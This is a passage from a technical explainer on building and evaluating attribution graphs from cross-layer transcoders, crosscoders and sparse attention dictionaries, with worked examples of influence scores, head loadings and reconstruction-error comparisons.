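The edge is 1.2. The graph shows only this total, so a reader can't tell that what the source writes at layer 3 slightly inhibits the target. Anything the source writes at layer 4 or later comes too late to affect the target.

Now suppose the target has two other inputs, an edge of 0.5 from the token's embedding and one of 0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges:

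h_t = 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0

If the target's threshold is 1.5, the feature is active with a value of 2.0, and the layer-1 feature supplied 60% of its input.

The threshold also limits what researchers can predict from an edge. If they halve the source's activation, its edge falls to 0.6 and the target's input falls to 1.4. That is below the threshold, so the target's activation drops from 2.0 to 0, whereas they would predict a drop of only 0.6 from the edge alone. *DifFRACT* states that the interactions are linear as long as the set of active features stays the same.

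A feature that other features have pushed below its threshold doesn't appear in the graph, even when it is important. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes something up, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin.

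### From edges to a graph

A complete graph has a node for every active feature at every token position, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, fewer than three were enough.

Each layer and token position also has an error node, which stands for the constant ε_ℓ. It can have outgoing edges, because what the features failed to reproduce still affects later features. It has no incoming edges, because the error is calculated by subtracting the CLT's prediction from the true output, which doesn't show what caused it. If much of a feature's input comes from error nodes, that part of the input can't be traced back any further. This happened with a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for an Office macro that steals passwords.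 Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data probably contains little text like this, so its predictions are likely to be poor when someone is trying to disguise a request.

Computing the edges is fast once a CLT exists. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on a given target. For each target, the program places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target takes its input, propagates it backwards through the frozen model, and takes the dot product of the result with each earlier node's output. Earlier methods for SAE circuits either switched features off one at a time, which needs a separate run for each feature, or used faster but less accurate estimates.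 *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses PLTs, reports times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

A graph for one prompt includes only features that are active on that prompt, which avoids most of the accidental connections that a graph covering every prompt would contain. In principle, researchers could read the prompt-independent weights between features at the same position as a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many of them have large weights between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections against about 150 million tokens of text and found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together.

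### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers have to decide which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score that covers all of a node's paths to the output, not just its direct edge, because an early feature may act mainly through later ones.

The influence calculation first takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total going into the edge's target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. In the worked example, the layer-4 feature gets a share of 0.6 from the layer-1 feature, 0.25 from the token and 0.15 from the error node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the layer-4 feature provides 40% of the output node's input, the path from the layer-1 feature through it has a strength of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the layer-1 feature also has a direct edge that makes up 10% of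 the output node's input, its influence on the output is 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34, assuming no other paths.

With N as the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)^(−1) − I

where I is the identity matrix. N covers paths with one edge, N² covers paths with two, and so on. The series comes to an end because every edge leads from an earlier layer to a later one. If the graph has several output nodes, the final score weights them by their probabilities.

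Because the score uses absolute values, a feature that strongly opposes the answer can score as high as one that promotes it. On 20 prompts, the score predicted the effect of switching off a feature in the original model better than either the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

To prune the graph, the program first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then weights each remaining edge by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges that together account for about 98% of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary, and the choice has a large effect on the graph. For a prompt about the fictional "International Advanced Security Group",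 the graph has 55 nodes at the default of 80%, 137 at 90% and 236 at 95%.

### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG" with 99% probability. The organisation doesn't exist, so the model probably had to build the acronym from the words.

The graph contains three main paths, one for each missing letter. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote D, A and G in the right places. These feed into features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the output. The word features act on the letter features through attention heads, which copy information from each word to the end of the prompt, where later features amplify it. Other features, which are active in the middle of an acronym that starts with N, also promote "DAG".

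This description is simplified. Three features fire on "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them by hand into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The diagram also simplifies the inputs to one of the "say DAG" features. Its largest positive edges come from features for "say D_" (0.068), "say _A" (0.065) and "say DA_" (0.058), but two error nodes also contribute 0.040 and 0.036. The edge with the largest magnitude is negative (−0.153) and comes from a feature for an n at the start of a word.

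To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of whole groups of features in the original model. CLT features write to many layers, so adding a feature's changed output at each layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice. For example, the change at layer 1 might cause the layer-2 MLP to produce part of the layer-2 change by itself, and the feature's own layer-2 output would then be added on top. To avoid this, they recorded the MLP outputs from an undisturbed run, added the changes to those recordings up to a chosen layer, and let the original MLPs run normally after that. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

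Reversing the "Group" features cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. Suppressing each word's features also weakened the features for the matching letter, and suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" features.

These results support the three paths, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to show up in the experiment, because the experiment applies the same linear connection that the edge measures, so the real test is whether effects also appear further along the path. The researchers also picked, for each group, the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. Reversing the "say _A" or "say DA_" features had only a minor effect on the answer, although the researchers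 did see an effect for "say _A" once they increased the strength to five times the original activation. The three paths also don't obviously explain the answer "ADA". If the model had lost only the G, one would expect an answer that starts with "DA", but it mostly chose something else.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which positions the attention heads copy from. The graph can't show this effect because it takes those positions, which each head's query-key (QK) part determines, as given. It does include each head's OV part, which determines what the head copies.

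A simple example shows how much this can hide:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". Transformers can do this with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Here, such a head attends to "Sally" because it followed the first "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out the interesting part, which is how the head finds the right token. It contains only edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output, so it shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt.

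Older methods could explain this behaviour in small attention-only models, so attribution graphs are a step backwards in this respect. The intervention experiments can't reveal the gap either, because they also freeze the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and say that for many other prompts the graphs were "essentially useless".

A similar gap appears when the model has to work out what to attend to. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer mainly to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features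 play a crucial role. Their best guess is that the features direct attention to the right answer, but they describe much of that account as conjecture.

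## How can an attribution graph be built from crosscoder features?

The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build from a CLT take attention patterns as given, so they couldn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the right option in the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues switched from building graphs with transcoders to using features of the residual stream, where researchers most often train crosscoders.

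A residual-stream crosscoder can't replace the MLPs as a CLT can, because its encoder only detects features in activations that the original model has already computed. An attribution graph built from crosscoder features therefore uses those features as nodes and connects them through the original model's computation.

An edge in a CLT graph is exact, but it describes a substitute for the MLPs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the part of a transcoder connection that stays the same for every prompt is a property of this substitute, and that no mathematical bound limits how far the substitute's errors distort the attributions. An edge computed through the original MLP instead describes the real model, but only approximately, and only near the model's state on that prompt.

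### Too many paths through attention

Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads carried the signal along each edge. This is hard to work out in a transcoder graph when the two features are several layers apart. Suppose a model has 16 attention heads per layer. At each layer, the signal can go through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 17 options. There are 17² = 289 paths over two layers and about 2 trillion over ten, without counting the different token positions the signal could visit. A CLT graph gets its edges from a single backward pass, which adds up all these paths but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Cross-layer decoders don't solve the problem, because what a CLT feature writes may still pass through many attention layers before it reaches the target. A search algorithm might find the important paths, but Kamath and colleagues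 left that for future work.

They solved this by putting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The signal then has to pass through a node before entering another attention layer, so no edge can contain a chain of attention heads. They call this checkpointing, and they tried three kinds of dictionary for it.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which replace the attention layers. Each feature has an encoder at the source token, a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns that moves its activation to other tokens, and a decoder that writes the result there. SAEs on the attention outputs are simpler to train, and researchers can combine them with a CLT for the MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues had already built graphs this way, but found the attention features less helpful than they had expected because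 a reader could often guess them from the CLT graph alone.

A more serious problem with both designs was that their errors built up, because they describe the residual stream at any layer as a sum of separate predictions, one for each attention layer and MLP up to that point. Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose to train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. Each SAE reads the stream that the original model produced, so it doesn't inherit the errors of earlier SAEs.

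### One edge, three parts

An edge in the new graph runs from a source feature s to a target feature t in the next layer. It is the sum of what attention heads carry, what passes through the MLP, and what the residual connection passes on unchanged. The attention part is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) · α_h(p_s, p_t)

where

- a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features;
- v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors;
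- O_h V_h is the matrix that head h applies to whatever it copies;
- α_h(p_s, p_t) is the attention that head h pays to the source's position from the target's.

Each term in this sum is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the target has an activation of 1.5. For head A, the dot product is 0.4 and the attention is 0.9, so its loading is 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.08. For head B, the dot product is 0.5 but the attention is only 0.1, so its loading is 0.15. Head A contributes 88% of the attention part, although head B would contribute more if both heads attended to the source equally. The next step is to find out why head A attended to the source so much more than head B did.

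Kamath and colleagues write this out for SAEs and say that the extension to WCCs is straightforward, but they don't give the equations. Lindsey and colleagues had sketched the main step in 2024. Suppose a WCC feature reads layer 1 and reconstructs all later layers, and its contribution to the reconstruction of layer 10 helps activate another feature there. A researcher can "hop back" and credit the layer-1 feature directly, instead of following the concept back through a chain of nearly identical SAE features, one for each layer. To combine this with head loadings, one would presumably use the feature's decoder vector for the layer just before the target.

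But the hop assumes that the concept stayed in the stream from layer 1 to layer 10. The decoder vector for layer 10 only records what is usually present at that layer when the feature is active. A layer in between could have removed the concept, and another could have written it again. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal description would probably differ from that of the underlying model.

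### What the gradient gets wrong

Kamath and colleagues calculate the MLP part of an edge using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the source changed slightly. They acknowledge that edges through the MLP are then no longer linear, so these edges may be uninterpretable or hold only for the given prompt.

Multiplying a feature's gradient by its input can give a different result from removing the feature. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s1 − s2), where s1 = 3 comes from one feature and s2 = 1 from another, so its output is 2. A small increase in s1 raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the input attributes 3 to s1. But removing s1 changes the output to ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, a drop of only 2.

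The mismatch depends on the other input. In the table, s1 is always 3, and the "actual effect" of an input is the neuron's output minus its output without that input.

| s2 | Output | Gradient credit for s1 | Actual effect of s1 | Gradient credit for s2 | Actual effect of s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

When s2 is 2.9, the neuron is barely active, but s1 still gets a credit of 3. A slight change in the prompt that moved s2 past 3 would reduce both credits to 0. When s2 is 4, for example, it gets no credit even though it is the only reason the neuron is off.

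CLT graphs also have thresholds, since a feature switches off when its input falls too low. Each threshold belongs to a node, and a reader can compare it with the sum of the node's incoming edges. A gradient edge, by contrast, combines the effects of every neuron in an MLP into a single number, which does not show how many of those neurons are close to switching on or off.

How much this matters depends on how many features share a neuron. If one feature supplied nearly all of a neuron's input, its gradient credit would be close to its actual effect. *Interactions between crosscoder features* found that in its small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of a neuron's total input from features, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved about 10% of the performance the model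 had with the full reconstruction. So most neurons in that model respond to combinations of features, and gradients are least reliable in that case. However, the crosscoder had only 1,536 features, and these figures could be quite different for a dictionary with millions.

As a possible remedy, the same study added a training penalty on every feature's input to a neuron except the strongest one's. This raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, and one of the penalised crosscoders kept 63% of the performance when only the strongest features remained. The study tested the penalty by removing features, so it is still unknown whether the penalty would also make the edges of an attribution graph more accurate.

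Another option is to average the gradient over a range of inputs. If s1 rises from 0 to 3 while s2 stays at 1, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the rise and 1 for the rest. The average is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 2. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark that removes connections between SAE features to see how quickly a model's output degrades, ranks the connections with integrated gradients, a method of this type. But the result depends on which inputs vary. Integrated gradients usually raises all the inputs together from a baseline. If the baseline were zero, this neuron would be active the whole way, and s1 would again get a credit of 3.

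### Why a head attends where it does

Once the head loadings have identified the heads behind an edge, QK attributions explain what those heads were looking for. A head gives every earlier token a score and then converts the scores into attention weights. The score is

x_q · W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the token that is looking (the query), x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to (the key), and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Both streams are sums of feature vectors, a bias and an error, so the score splits into one term for each pair of components. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs of features, and researchers look at the largest.

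In the multiple-choice question, a fairly small group of heads connected option B to the answer. The important key-side feature was for correct answers, and the important query-side feature was for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, as described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The query's bias term also contributed, so these heads seem to favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt calls for one.

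Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and, in further runs, also switching it on for option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism that earlier graphs had only suggested. They couldn't fully explain how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature appears to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide its inputs from other tokens. Working with the residual stream kept error nodes from dominating everywhere but didn't eliminate them.

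Head loadings matter most when prompts with opposite answers activate similar features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" help activate a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow prompt, and a feature for discordant statements in the red prompt. The features on "banana" differ somewhat between the prompts, but these differences don't explain the opposite answers.

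The explanation is that one set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carries the edge when the colour is right, and another set, the discordance heads, carries it when the colour is wrong. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" does the opposite. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first recalls the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the prompt.

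A QK attribution explains an attention score, but how much attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to option B mainly because something lowered the scores of A and C. The method calculates those scores too, but researchers have to find the important negative terms by hand. Many models also adjust queries and keys by token position, and breaking the residual stream into features misses this effect.

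### Graphs that use a weakly causal crosscoder

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the fullest published graph with crosscoder features. The study is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. Its main part uses features from a WCC with 10 million features.

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", won't fit. The graph contains features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current one. Together they activate features for how much room is left. These combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature that predicts a line break.

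At first the graph had the same gap as the multiple-choice graph. It contained edges from the previous line break to the features that predict a new line break, but it did not show the reason for those edges. QK attributions showed the reason. The most important key feature represented a previous line of 40–60 characters, and the most important query feature represented a position 35–50 characters into the current line. This led the researchers to heads that attend to the previous line break when the current character count is slightly below the line width. Several of these heads work together, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line.

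The researchers first tried to work out the mechanism without looking at the graph, partly to test whether features were useful, and made little progress. This is some evidence for the method, though from a single case. They also replaced the model's average activation for one character count with that for another, which changed its estimate of its position in the line and whether it broke the line. This supports the overall mechanism, but the experiment changed a six-dimensional part of the residual stream rather than individual crosscoder features, so it didn't test the graph's edges one by one.

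The study also found that using separate features complicates the graph. The model represents the character count as a position along a curve, which ten crosscoder features divide into overlapping segments. Usually two or three of them are active at once, so a graph needs several nodes and many edges to represent one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could avoid it for line breaking by describing the curve directly, but this took a lot of work and would be harder for concepts that don't vary along an obvious scale.

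Luger and colleagues also use a 10-million-feature WCC in HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying one attention head at a time across many texts. It applies QK attributions without building a complete graph. Their results show that a single prompt can give a very misleading picture of what a head does. They re-examined a head that selects the answer in the multiple-choice example and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activated it most. The head seems to have a broader role, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and it does something similar in sentiment classification and dialogue. They think it has one general function but aren't fully convinced.

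Another head attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The QK attributions for individual examples fit a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried the years one after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions were correct for each example but didn't show where the behaviour stopped.

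Kim, Kim and colleagues built circuits from residual-stream features in vision transformers. They used SAEs, not crosscoders, to analyse 6,600 features across all the layers, and call the result a "residual replacement model".

### Making attention interpretable and keeping the replacement

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, built complete replacement models that use transcoders for the MLPs and a second kind of dictionary, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), for attention. A Lorsa layer approximates one of the model's attention layers with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes in a single direction, much like a transcoder feature, so it can be a node in the graph. Lorsa also learns its own query and key computations, whereas a multi-token transcoder reuses the original model's attention patterns.

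This approach keeps the advantages of transcoders that Kamath and colleagues gave up. Signals pass through features instead of the original neurons, so the MLP edges are linear again, and the replacement can run without the original MLPs or attention layers. The approach can also explain attention. For each Lorsa node, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attending from one position to another. Neuronpedia can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and its *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists the dictionaries' release date as April 2026.

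In the first, much smaller test, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and the MLPs of a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of induction. The team found nothing more interesting in that model and attributed this to the model's limited abilities.

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier tried to train replacement attention layers. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results were always somewhat messy, and they concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy. They attributed the trouble mainly to training, which was hard to optimise and to scale to many heads. Lorsa has different drawbacks. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so Luger and colleagues expect behaviours such as copying, which can involve many directions, to split into many heads. The query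 and key computations also remain complicated, so it can be hard to understand where a Lorsa node attends even when what it writes is simple.

A complete replacement model can also be wrong in more ways. Researchers using a crosscoder graph study the original attention heads, and they are uncertain about the features and the gradients. If they use a complete replacement, they also need to check that each Lorsa head attends to a token for the same reason the original model did. Because a complete replacement predicts every attention and MLP output separately, errors can build up in the residual stream, as they did with Anthropic's multi-token transcoders.

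Another option is to keep the CLT graph and simplify the model's attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to use as few attention connections as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its possible connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29. With so few connections left, the researchers could identify which heads contributed to an edge without putting features at every layer. However, the resulting graph describes the fine-tuned model, and the original may well have solved the task in another way, because the fine-tuning is meant to push the model towards simpler circuits.

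## How much of the model does each method capture?

Papers on crosscoders and CLTs both report a reconstruction error, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. Suppose the residual stream at some layer has a variance of 100, with 96 from earlier layers and 4 from the MLP that has just written to the stream, and the two parts are uncorrelated. A reconstruction that reproduces the old part perfectly and misses the new part completely has an error of 4% on the residual stream but 100% on the MLP's output.

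A crosscoder with a 4% error could therefore capture nothing of what this MLP did, or it could reproduce the MLP's contribution perfectly and miss 4 units of the older material.

Converting a CLT's error into a crosscoder's is no easier. Suppose the stream has 100 units of variance, with 4 from each of ten MLPs and 60 from the token embeddings and attention layers. If a CLT misses 10% of each MLP's variance and everything is uncorrelated, the missing parts add up to 10 × 0.4 = 4 units, which is again 4% of the stream. But the CLT only had to predict the 40 units from the MLPs, because it leaves the embeddings and attention layers in place.

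There is some evidence that this matters in practice. McDougall and colleagues replaced Gemma 3's activations with their SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The residual-stream SAEs consistently hurt prediction more than those for MLP and attention outputs, even though the reconstruction errors were roughly comparable, because the same percentage of the whole stream is a larger loss.

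Comparing L0 across methods requires similar care, because the L0 of a CLT or crosscoder normally covers all its layers at once, while the L0 of a single-layer dictionary covers only one. In a 26-layer model, separate dictionaries with an L0 of 10 per layer have a total of 260 active features per token.

### Reconstruction errors of cross-layer transcoders

These are the results for the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained:

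| Model | Features | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, and more than twice as many were active on each token, but its error was nearly twice as large. Adding features reduced the error for both models. L0 stayed about the same for the 18-layer model and fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the researchers had to increase Haiku's sparsity penalty as they added features to stop L0 from rising. CLTs did better than PLTs on error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores.

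Open CLTs for small models are in a similar range. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training them, reports that CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explained about 70–80% of the variance, an error of 20–30%.

Some CLTs have a skip connection, a linear path from an MLP's input to its output. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders and CLTs with and without it, and found that it lowered the error at a given L0 for both. But with a skip connection, part of each MLP's output comes from a matrix that is always active and has no label. If such a CLT has an error of 10%, its features and the linear path together account for 90% of the variance, and the features alone may account for much less. An attribution graph can still trace influence through the linear path, so this is less of a problem for finding connections than for judging how much the features explain.

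### When the replacement runs by itself

The full replacement for the 18-layer model, with no error terms added back, chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Agreement was higher with larger dictionaries, and higher for cross-layer transcoders than for per-layer transcoders.

An average error of 11.5% can lead to a different answer half the time because substitutes that are each quite good can still fail together. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, because its first layer has none. If replacing each one left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, and these chances were independent, the token would survive all 17 replacements 0.96^17 ≈ 50% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent; each one changes the input to the next layer.

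*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three tests that help to separate these effects:

- In the clean-input test, every encoder reads the residual stream of the original model, as in normal CLT training.
- In the error-propagating test, each encoder reads a stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers.
- In the single-layer test, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

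A dictionary that copied each MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well on all three tests. If a dictionary does much worse on the error-propagating test than on the clean-input test, the cause is errors compounding across layers. Researchers can also train dictionaries in error-propagating mode, which exposes the features to distorted inputs.

The same paper found that PLTs and CLTs had a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than VPD, a method that breaks down the model's parameters instead of its activations. This held for all three of its sparsity measures. However, the paper cautions that the training objectives differed. VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reduce the error at each layer, so the comparison may understate what transcoders can do.

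The most detailed results for full replacement come from image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and let the CLTs' errors compound without adding any back. The table gives the results on ImageNet-100, a 100-category classification task, when CLTs replaced every MLP at every token position.

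| Model | How the CLT selects active features | Average reconstruction error | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | JumpReLU | 5.0% | 84.3 → 83.1 (−1.2) |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 largest positive values | 5.5% | 84.3 → 80.9 (−3.4) |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 largest absolute values | 9.2% | 84.3 → 70.8 (−13.6) |
| ViT-B/32 | 128 largest positive values | 10.1% | 80.4 → 68.9 (−11.5) |
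| ViT-B/32 | JumpReLU | 10.2% | 80.4 → 71.6 (−8.8) |
| ViT-B/32 | 128 largest absolute values | 15.0% | 80.4 → 60.3 (−20.2) |

Replacement works well when the error is about 5%, but lowers accuracy by roughly ten points when the error is about 10%. Accuracy doesn't always fall as error rises, and the rows aren't fully matched because JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active features. Error also varies between layers, which the averages don't show. On another dataset, the error of one ViT-B/32 CLT was at most 4% at the first and last layers but about 14% in the layers between the middle and the end.

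When every MLP in ViT-B/32 was replaced, PLTs kept slightly more accuracy than CLTs on all three datasets: 70.1% against 68.9% on ImageNet-100, 53.9% against 51.1% on CIFAR-100, and 39.5% against 39.1% on COCO. Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite in their language model. CLTs may have done worse in ViT-B/32 because a CLT feature writes to many layers, so a feature that switches on or off by mistake causes errors in all of them.

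The same study got much better results when it replaced the MLPs only at the classification token, an extra token whose final vector CLIP uses to classify the image. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's even with the MLPs in all 12 layers replaced. But this is a much easier test than replacing them at every token, because the original MLPs still processed every patch of the image, and attention could pass their results to the classification token.

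In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report far higher agreement for PLTs in four Qwen-3 models. The replacement chose the same top token as the original on 97.3% to 98.7% of 150 prompts, depending on the model. The prompts followed a few fixed templates for memory tasks, so they were probably easier than varied text.

A bigger uncertainty is that Mao and colleagues don't say whether this test included the error terms they add back when they build graphs. If it did, the agreement is no evidence about the transcoders, because a local replacement matches the original whatever its features do, and rounding could explain the few mismatches. It seems quite possible that the test included them, because the two models' output probabilities were so close. Mao and colleagues found no circuits for extracting or recalling facts in the smallest model, and they cite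 its 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument only works if the test left the error terms out.

### When the original activations are kept

In a local replacement model, the errors appear in the attribution graph as error nodes and don't compound. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than from these nodes.

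The completeness score measures the share of direct influence on each node that comes from features or tokens, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score covers whole paths, measuring the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

Suppose every node in a simple chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if there are two edges between the token and the output, and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if there are four.

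Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for an example graph from the 18-layer model. The prompt is "Examiner interviews are available via", and the next token is "telephone":

| Dictionary, with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one prompt. Across all the test prompts, the researchers found that moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding more features also helped a lot, though with diminishing returns.

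The example closely resembles the chain. The CLT and the PLTs account for almost the same share of each node's inputs but differ greatly in replacement score. CLT graphs tend to have shorter paths, so influence can come from an error node in fewer places. Much of the CLT's advantage on this prompt may therefore come from its shorter paths rather than from features that reproduce the MLPs better. Whether shorter paths are desirable depends on whether the original model's computation is equally short.

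Both scores also use absolute values, so positive and negative contributions count in full even when they cancel out. A replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean the features produce 61% of the answer's probability.

Comparing scores from different papers is also risky. CLT-Forge reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for its CLTs. Both are higher than in the telephone example, even though the reconstruction errors are higher too, but the models, prompts and numbers of active features all differ. Some tools also define the scores differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes its definitions from the website Neuronpedia. These count only features that a researcher has put into groups, so the scores depend on the grouping as well as on the dictionary.

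The name "replacement score" is misleading because the score comes from a model with its errors added back. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* classes it as a measure of reconstruction. To measure replacement, the paper uses the share of top tokens that match and the difference in output probabilities between the original model and the fully substituted one.

Pruning lowers the scores further if the removed nodes count as errors. For the prompt about the fictional "International Advanced Security Group", the graph's completeness is 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default), and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in papers are usually smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

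The share of influence that comes from error nodes can vary a lot within a model. *DifFRACT* built graphs for an image generator with PLTs, adding the errors back. The generator processes text and image patches in separate streams. When the target was a text feature, earlier features supplied 84% of the influence on it. For image features, they supplied only 46%, and error nodes supplied 30%. (Some of that 30% is influence that the program didn't trace any further, so it isn't all reconstruction error.)

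Average scores are even less informative about unusual prompts, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. In the graph for the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro, refusal features were active where the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The average error of 21.7% doesn't reveal this gap because it comes mostly from ordinary text. Researchers have to check the error nodes in a particular prompt's graph to see how much the CLT captures on that prompt.

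### How crosscoders compare with sparse autoencoders

The main results for crosscoders are comparisons with SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. Which did better depends on what is held equal between the crosscoder and the SAEs.

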